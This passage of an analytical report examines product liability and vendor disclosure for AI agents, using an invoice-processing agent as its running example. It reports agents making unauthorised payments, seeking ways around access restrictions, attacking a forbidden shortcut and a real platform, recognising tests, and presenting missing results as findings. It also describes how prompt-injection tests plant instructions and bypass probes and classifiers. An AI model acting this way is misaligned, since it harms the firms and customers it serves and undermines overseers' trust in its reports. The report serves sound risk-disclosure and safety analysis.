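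Suppliers sometimes win outright. In an opinion that Justia reproduces, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law upheld judgment for the chemical company Celanese on the sophisticated user defence, even though a jury had found against the company.

The last two rules matter more to the model's developer. It sells to thousands of vendors and cannot write to all their customers, which makes it look like a bulk supplier. But Mittal (2017) notes in *The “sophisticated-intermediary” defense* that the bulk supplier rule does not cover asbestos, because asbestos reaches the end user without substantial change. A model's tendency to follow hidden text may also reach the customer largely unchanged by the vendor's harness. Under the component rule, the developer would probably not be liable to the customer if the model was sound and the vendor connected it carelessly to a mailbox. It could be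 liable if the model was defective, or if its engineers helped to design the agent and the design caused the injury.

### When a warning is not enough

Under the Restatement (Second), a seller could argue that a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who followed its warning. The Restatement (Third) rejects that reasoning. A warning that leaves much of a danger in place does not excuse a seller who could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

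The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The mechanic still won because competitors already used a stronger design, and the jury could find that it would have prevented the explosion.

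A vendor of invoice agents faces the same difficulty. It might warn the firm to check every answer about product safety when it could have kept text from unverified emails out of the customer chat. If a rival product already has such a barrier, the warning will not help the vendor much. However, no known design removes prompt injection completely, and a warning is meant for the risk that remains. The trade publication In Compliance Magazine, written for product engineers, lists the manufacturer's duties in this order: design to eliminate or minimise the foreseeable risk, and also warn.

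Courts worry about too much warning as well as too little. An extra sentence costs almost nothing to print, so leaving it out can look careless if it might have prevented even a few injuries. But Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes that too many warnings can confuse users or make them stop noticing. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by propane argued that the label on the cylinder should have given more detail about how gas escapes and ignites. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim. It reasoned that the main drawback of each added item is that it takes up the reader's attention and weakens the other items. A vendor that lists sixty hazards in alphabetical order may therefore have a poor defence if the hazard that caused the harm was far down the list.

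### Why the firm can rarely sue over its own loss

The firm that lost $50,000 is in a much weaker position than the poisoned customer. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product itself. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer that has lost only money must generally rely on its contract. The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that commercial parties can agree on who bears such losses and adjust the price accordingly.

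Suing for negligence would not help much because, as Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. In his example, which is close to the invoice agent, a developer's carelessness causes a sales agent to malfunction and defraud a consumer. Under existing law nobody would be liable in negligence, a result he calls a "remedial black hole".

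So the firm must look to its contract, which the vendor probably wrote. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales of goods that nearly every state has adopted, a seller can disclaim implied promises of quality. It can also exclude liability for consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which courts rarely find in contracts between businesses. Such terms do not block a claim by the poisoned customer, who never agreed to them. An express statement is harder to disclaim. If the vendor states as a fact that the agent cannot change bank details without approval, and the statement forms part of the bargain, it can be a warranty even if the contract disclaims all others. This gives vendors' lawyers a reason to remove precise statements from documents for buyers. It is disputed whether the Code applies to software that the vendor hosts and the firm never possesses.

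There is an exception for lies. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its clutches met the agreed specification. The California Supreme Court let the helicopter maker sue in tort for its economic losses because the maker had relied on the supplier's affirmative misrepresentations. A vendor that invents an attack rate is therefore more exposed to liability than one that gives no figure. This is fair, but it does little to encourage vendors to give figures.

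### What courts have decided about AI

Product liability applies to products, which the Restatement (Third) defines mainly as tangible property. Judges disagree about whether software qualifies. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts treated software as a service for decades but have recently begun to treat some of it as a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that a ride-hailing app was a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent.

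*Garcia* is the main AI ruling on failure to warn. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. It made four decisions that bear on vendors:

- The app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.
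- The failure-to-warn claim could proceed, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the danger.
- Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology and helped to integrate it.
- The court was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

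At this stage of a case, a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so this court decided only that those claims would be enough if proved. The parties settled in January 2026, and no jury considered whether the company's warnings were adequate. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* correctly describes the product question as still open in the law as a whole, though the judge answered it for this complaint.

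The other large cases still consist mostly of allegations and replies. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). This puts the cases under one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or is defective. In one suit against the company, parents allege both a defective design and a failure to warn after their son's suicide (McGuireWoods, 2025). OpenAI has answered similar claims by pointing to its safety testing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn.

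In March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's death, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, had drawn the son into delusions (O'Brien, 2026). In May Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims really concern the chatbot's output and that product liability does not suit intangible ideas (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). If that argument succeeds, it would also help a vendor whose agent gave false safety advice. The vendor would say that the agent's words caused the customer's injury, and the customer would reply that the defect was the missing barrier between strangers' emails and the chat.

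California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community at large, rather than on a failure to warn. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it tested such models under strict control, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The legal theory matters to vendors because a reassuring statement about safeguards can lead to a lawsuit even where no rule required the company to say anything.

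### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has legislated on much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly makes software a product, including software used over the internet. The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

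A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions, labelling, design, foreseeable uses and cybersecurity. As in *Martinez*, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

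Two provisions should worry a vendor that keeps its test results private. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. A lawsuit could therefore make public the attack tests that the vendor had declined to show its customers.

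The poisoned customer could sue the vendor and, if the model was a defective component, the developer too. The firm could not recover its $50,000, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and the loss of data they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely economic loss. A company can sue only in an injured person's place, as an insurer might after paying the customer. The directive is meant for people who had no chance to bargain over the risk. A firm can negotiate warranties and a price, so its losses remain a matter for contract and national law.

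### Product liability or negligence

American scholars disagree about which branch of tort law should govern AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues for product liability, with the regulation of medical products as a model. Sharkey's central claim is that lawsuits by injured people bring out facts about what went wrong when a technology is new and regulators do not yet know enough to write good rules. Liability also puts pressure on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Sharkey answers the objection that AI systems keep changing after sale by noting that liability for drugs and medical devices already works alongside continued monitoring.

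Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which depends on whether a company took reasonable care. Product liability applies only to sale or commercial distribution, so it does not cover stolen models or agents that a developer runs internally. On that view, it would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not sold the agents involved. Product liability can also be too broad, since a hobbyist who builds an app on a free model might be liable as part of the chain of distribution. And jurors who focus on the finished product may pay too little attention to how the company tested and safeguarded it.

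The California Supreme Court recently limited negligence liability by holding that drug makers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market sooner, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. A vendor that held back a version of its agent more resistant to manipulation would probably cite that decision.

The two positions on warnings are closer than they look. Section 2(c) already depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable warnings, and Ramakrishnan accepts that this part of product liability is close to negligence. They differ more over whether liability brings information out or keeps it hidden. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates its product's risks creates a record that plaintiffs' lawyers can use to show that it knew about them, which can lead to punitive damages. Strict liability would make this worse, because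 careful testing would no longer count as a defence. Sharkey's mechanism works after injured people have sued, while Ramakrishnan is concerned with what companies choose to find out beforehand. Both effects are plausible, but the second is probably stronger for invoice agents. The typical loss is money, and the economic loss rule keeps most such cases out of tort, so there would be few lawsuits to bring information out.

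Ramakrishnan would have courts change this by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. That duty would cover an agent that cheats customers out of refunds, but it would not clearly cover one that a fraudster has fooled, because being deceived is neither a crime nor a tort. An alternative in the same article, a duty based on clear expectations of safety, might cover the fooled agent if buyers can reasonably expect an invoice agent to resist false invoices. Under that duty, a vendor could protect itself by telling buyers how often the agent fails.

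## Disclosing what an agent can do and how it fails

A vendor that tells buyers how often its agent fails must also tell them what tasks it was tested on and under what conditions, because the failure rate depends on both. The claim "Our agent gets 95% of invoices right" could be based on twenty tidy PDFs that the vendor picked or ten thousand scans from real customers. The firm with the invoice agent needs to know which test the vendor ran before it can decide which payment proposals a clerk must check.

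### What a usable claim states

A claim about what an agent can do has to name the task. Zapier, whose software connects business applications, tests models on office workflows, and its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists a top score of 65% in finance but only 46% in customer support. The invoice agent does both kinds of work, so an average would not show how much weaker it is likely to be at customer chat. Rankings also change with the task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

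The buyer also needs the model's version and its effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning before it acts. Zapier publishes each model's result at the setting where it performed best. Google's Gemini 4 Neon led in sales at its extra-high setting, in finance at medium and in operations at low, so a firm that runs an agent at one setting should not expect all three scores. Developers can also report the setting incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a published report on tests of the models' capabilities and safety, at first gave the wrong effort level for a test of running a vending-machine business. Anthropic corrected it two days later.

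When vendors claim that an agent can do a task, they should also disclose how long it takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of response time. That would be fast enough to process invoices that arrive overnight, but too slow for a customer waiting in a chat.

A developer's score depends on its choice of harness, the software around the model, and the same model may score higher or lower in a vendor's harness. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also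 ran with stronger harnesses, which may account for some of that gain.

A change in grading can change a score even when the agent stays the same. HealthBench Professional tests answers to clinicians' questions, and longer answers tend to earn more points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 on this test before OpenAI adjusted for length and 51.8 afterwards. An invoice vendor can grade its agent better by comparing each proposal with what the accounts department eventually paid than by using a points scheme. Well-known tests can also be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined eight benchmarks in one round of reviews. It verified one, found three flawed and could not judge the other four for lack of information.

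Finally, vendors should report the number of runs behind each rate. An agent that gets 19 of 20 invoices right scores 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. If it gets 950 of 1,000 right, the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96.3%. These ranges account only for chance in the sample, not for differences between the vendor's test invoices and the firm's own.

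### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Epoch measured that gap by giving AI models its own employees' work, from designing graphics to planning research projects, and marking the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

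In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. That percentage is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and work can satisfy most items and still be useless. For example, a payment proposal with the right supplier, amount and due date but the wrong bank account meets three of four requirements, yet the money would go to the wrong recipient. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task in that round if a person had submitted it.

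One of the failures in that round would have been hard for a manager to catch by reading only the conclusion. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly observes that the weak spots of the newest models are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. A vendor should therefore print a few real failures in full beside its failure rate.

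Epoch's work is research, so the gap may be smaller for invoices. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Reading an ordinary invoice is similar to making the chart, but deciding whether a disputed delivery justifies withholding payment is much more like the open-ended research. A vendor that sells an agent for both tasks should report its performance on each separately.

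### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and one attempt has no effect on the next. Over *k* attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance that every attempt succeeds = *p*^*k*

Benchmark reports often use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, five independent attempts give a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%. If a vendor reports "99%" without naming the measure, the buyer can't tell whether the agent succeeds consistently or just at least once in several attempts.

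At-least-once is the right measure when someone can easily recognise a good result. For example, a programmer can have an agent write five versions of a function, run the tests and keep the one that passes. The firm with the invoice agent pays each bill once and often cannot tell whether a proposal is right without redoing the work, so it needs to know how often the agent gets every attempt right. OpenAI uses this stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful help. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts.

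If an agent processes each invoice correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 invoices in a batch right is about 36% (0.95^20).

| Success rate per invoice | Chance that all 20 are right | Average errors per 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

At 95% accuracy, nearly two batches in three contain an error, so the clerk has to check every batch. At 99.9%, the firm might reasonably check only large payments and new suppliers.

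The 36% figure holds only if failures are independent, and often they are not. A large supplier may change its invoice layout, or the agent may store a wrong rule in its memory and apply it for a week. Errors then come in clusters, so the firm sees more clean batches than the formula predicts and an occasional very bad one. In the extreme case, all 20 invoices succeed or fail together, so 95% of batches are perfect and 5% are entirely wrong.

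Failures can also depend on the type of document. Suppose the agent misreads every credit note and nothing else, and each batch of 20 contains exactly one credit note. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but every batch contains an error, and retrying the credit note fails too. A 95% average is therefore compatible with any share of error-free batches from zero to 95%.

Vendors can find out which pattern they have by running every test invoice several times. If each run has an independent 95% chance of being right, about 77% of invoices will come out right in all of five runs. If instead 95% of invoices come out right every time and the rest never do, the agent has a fixed weakness. The vendor can then look for what the failing invoices have in common. Telling the firm what that is would be more useful than giving it a more precise average, because the firm could send such documents straight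 to a clerk.

### Harmful actions that no attacker prompted

An agent may pay a bill, share a file or delete a record without authority because doing so helps it finish the job, and this can do more damage than a wrong answer. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behavior in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions, included by default, that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

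| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
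| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and a small one to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI deliberately made the tests hard, so these rates don't predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary use. A 4.3% rate does not mean that a firm making 2,000 payments a year would make 86 unauthorised ones, because most invoices contain no such trap. The rates are more useful for comparing models and identifying which kinds of harm to guard against. Unauthorised transactions remained among the most common harms even with the policy on. The policy is also only text that the model usually follows, whereas a payment system that won't release money without a clerk's approval works even if the model ignores its instructions. A vendor should say which of these safeguards its product relies on.

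A percentage improvement is much less useful than a pair of rates. When it announced Astra to businesses, OpenAI wrote that the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal computer-use test. That test may not be the one in the table, where the reduction is 82% without the policy and a little over 60% with it. The figure with the policy is the closest to what a customer would get.

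The results also depend heavily on which situations are tested. In another test, each run began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that it had switched off the surrounding safeguards. Still, 19% is far higher than 3%. An invoice agent will sometimes find that it lacks permission to open a supplier's record, and the vendor should disclose what the agent does when that happens.

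Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which is another reason for caution. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did it at significant rates. Anthropic also reported that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal.

Replaying ordinary work comes closer to forecasting how an agent will behave in use. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and the more serious kinds of misbehaviour occurred about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The vendor of an invoice-processing agent could similarly replay a consenting customer's invoices from last year, with the payment system disconnected.

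All of these results can also become outdated. On 22 September, less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was in use. A vendor that has moved its agent to the newer model cannot assume that the older model's rates still apply.

### Incident history

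Vendors should disclose past incidents because a real incident can expose a kind of failure that their tests did not cover. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard hacking exercise, of the kind those agents had been working on, along with a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, and GPT-6 Astra attacked it in none.

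Incidents have changed developers' own assessments too. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Each entry in an incident history should cover what the agent did, which model version and safeguards were in place, what harm followed and what the vendor changed. The safeguards matter because a test setup can differ greatly from the product. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI is right, its customers were less exposed than the attack alone would suggest, though the company is judging its own products.

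A claim of "no known incidents" also needs context, because it means a good deal from a vendor with a thousand customers, a year of logs and an easy way to report trouble, but very little from one that launched last month.

### Limits that the user cannot see

A vendor or developer may also restrict an agent on purpose, and a deployer that does not know about the restriction will misread the results. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, that some safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing leading AI models, and that users would not be told when this happened. Its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology were visible to users. The programmer Simon Willison described the policy as "tucked away" in the card, which is more than 300 pages long, and reported a huge outcry.

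Anthropic reversed itself within 48 hours. Goldman (2026) reported the change on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that, from that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said visible safeguards take time to get right because people can probe them for weaknesses, whereas invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

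Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should bar itself from using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards. Whichever side is right, a deployer needs to know when a limit applies.

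Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly valid, because an attacker who sees every refusal can reword the request until the refusals stop. But secrecy also means that a customer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is bad at the task or the developer has held it back, and any test the customer runs may measure the safeguard instead of the model. A company can keep its detection methods private and still tell users each time a limit takes effect, which is roughly what Anthropic ended up doing.

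The episode also shows that disclosing a policy in one line of a long document is not enough. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but a user who got a weak answer had no way to connect it to the policy. Deployers need a general description of such policies beforehand and a signal when one affects an answer.

After the change, that signal depended on how a customer accessed the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to the latest Opus model and the user saw a notice. Companies that called the model from their own software received a refusal by default, along with the category of reason for it. They could instead choose automatic fallback, which the response would record. Most agent vendors call the model this way, so the notice reaches the vendor's harness first, and the firm with the invoice agent sees it only if the vendor passes it on.

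An invoice for laboratory chemicals might conceivably set off a false alarm in safeguards meant to stop hacking or biological weapons. Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly, and would improve the precision of its detection later. If an invoice agent continues on the older model, Opus 4.8, after a false alarm, the vendor's test results for Fable 5 no longer describe it. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects to a professional standard, about half of Fable 5's share.

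For each such limit, a deployer therefore needs to know:

- which subjects or uses trigger it, at least by category, and which uses the terms of sale forbid outright;
- whether the agent refuses, hands the task to another model or continues with reduced ability;
- which model takes over, and how that model performed on the same tests;
- how often the limit takes effect on ordinary work of the deployer's kind;
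- whether the deployer can change the setting, and where the logs record each event.

A vendor may also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an outage or higher costs during busy periods. The firm needs the same information in those cases, because it set its approval rules using reliability figures for the previous model.

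## Disclosing how easily outsiders can manipulate an agent

A reliability rate from tests on ordinary invoices doesn't measure how an agent performs when someone is trying to fool it, and a fraudster can send a second email if the first one fails. Vendors therefore need separate tests for prompt injection. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed, which means little unless they also state the test conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, gives results for this one model that work out at 0%, 0.56%, 3.70% and 32.5%, each correct for the conditions tested.

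### What goes into an attack success rate

To test an agent, the developer gives it an ordinary task, plants a malicious instruction in something the agent will read during the task, and checks whether the agent carries out the instruction. A task together with its surroundings is called a scenario, and each try at using a scenario to manipulate the agent is called an attempt.

An agent's vulnerability to manipulation can depend as much on the surface, meaning the kind of environment it works in, as on the model. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding but 29.7% in a web browser. A setting can also have opposite effects on different surfaces. Extended thinking lets a model reason at length before it acts. It lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

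The number of attempts matters because an attacker with 200 tries will succeed in more scenarios than one with ten. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive. Its attackers work directly on the test scenarios, while a real attacker does not know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every try. These obstacles are only partly reassuring for the invoice agent's deployer, since anyone can email the accounts department as often as they like.

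Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks. Others use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes its approach in response to what the model does. Anthropic warns that fixed lists can create false confidence, because a model may resist every known attack but fall to a new one. Adaptive attackers can also be out of date. Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that had been refined against earlier models. An attacker refined against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

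OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, a model the company trained to find weaknesses in other models. One reason it gives for building the attacker is that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the common tests, meaning they scored too high for the tests to show which model was better.

The last condition is whether the developer switched the safeguards on. Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Its strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

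The main results for Opus 5, with extended thinking on, were:

| Surface | Attacker | Scenarios × attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, after practice on earlier models | 40 × 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios (probes) |
| Computer use (operating a desktop through its screen) | Shade, adapted to these scenarios | 14 × 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario (probes) |
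| Browser | Professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find weaknesses | 129 × 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | No attempts; no scenarios (auto mode) |

Small counts like these vary by chance. When Anthropic turned on the probes for Mythos 5 in coding, the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly. The probes probably did not make the model easier to fool. If 4 of 40 scenarios are broken, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate for such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

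Percentages can hide how small a test was. In a February 2026 report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technology news site VentureBeat wrote that the model's breach rate in a graphical interface reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them after 200 attempts. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the later tests used the same scenarios, the number breached without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5. That would be real progress, though on a very small sample.

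### Why a rate per attempt cannot be scaled up

A security officer may want to know the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. For Opus 5 in coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, overestimates this result when *p* is the attacker's success rate per attempt. It gives 1 − 0.9944^200, or about 67%, which would be about 27 scenarios.

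The formula fails because successful attacks, like an agent's errors on invoices, come in clusters. Attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. In computer use, the extreme case, the attacker made 2,800 attempts and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario.

The same thing happens with other models and tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but it is far off for a hundred.

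| Test (without added safeguards, except where unknown) | Success per attempt | Attempts | Broken, if attempts were independent | Actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, current Gray Swan benchmark (safeguards unknown) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
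| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark (safeguards unknown) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Scaling up the rate per attempt overstated the danger in every row. But publishing only that rate could leave buyers too optimistic, because the broken scenarios were weaker than the average suggests. In the 13 broken coding scenarios, about 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the published rate.

Even with clustering, a firm can calculate the average number of successes to expect. If 200 hostile emails a year reach the invoice agent, and they succeed as often as the attempts in the coding test, the average is 200 × 0.56%, or about 1.1 a year. But few firms would experience that average. A firm whose set-up resembles the 27 resistant scenarios would probably see no successes, while one that resembles the 13 weak ones would see three or four. Because the firm cannot tell from the average which group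 it belongs to, it needs the vendor to describe what the weak scenarios had in common so that it can avoid the same set-up.

### What zero successes can show

In the browser tests with auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The two positions are compatible, because attacks that occasionally succeed could still fail in all 129 scenarios.

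To estimate how high the true rate could still be, we can assume that attackers have the same chance *p* of succeeding in each scenario within ten attempts. The chance that they fail in all 129 scenarios is then (1 − *p*)^129, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 2.3%. If the true rate were any higher, they would fail in every scenario less than one time in twenty. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out success rates above about 2.3% per scenario, with ten attempts at each. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

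The vendor cannot justify a lower limit by counting all 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are closer to one test than to ten. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the vendor would need to test about 3,000 different scenarios without a single successful manipulation.

The limit also holds only for scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing. It also kept those environments out of training, so the model had not learned them. But the tests covered only browsing in one product and attacks that red-teamers had thought of by July. An invoice agent that reads email next spring will be doing a different task and facing newer attacks.

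According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to manipulate Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February failed, even without safeguards. But in the coding tests that Anthropic published in July, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, a newer model, in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking on. The newer model may have been weaker, but it seems more likely that the test had become harder, because developers keep improving their automated attackers. In either case, a deployer that had relied on the February figure would have been wrong.

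### Why vendors' figures do not compare

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published attack success rates for all three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's averages, from an update of 3 August. Anthropic's card, published ten days earlier, gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan.

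| Model | OpenAI's own tests, success per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

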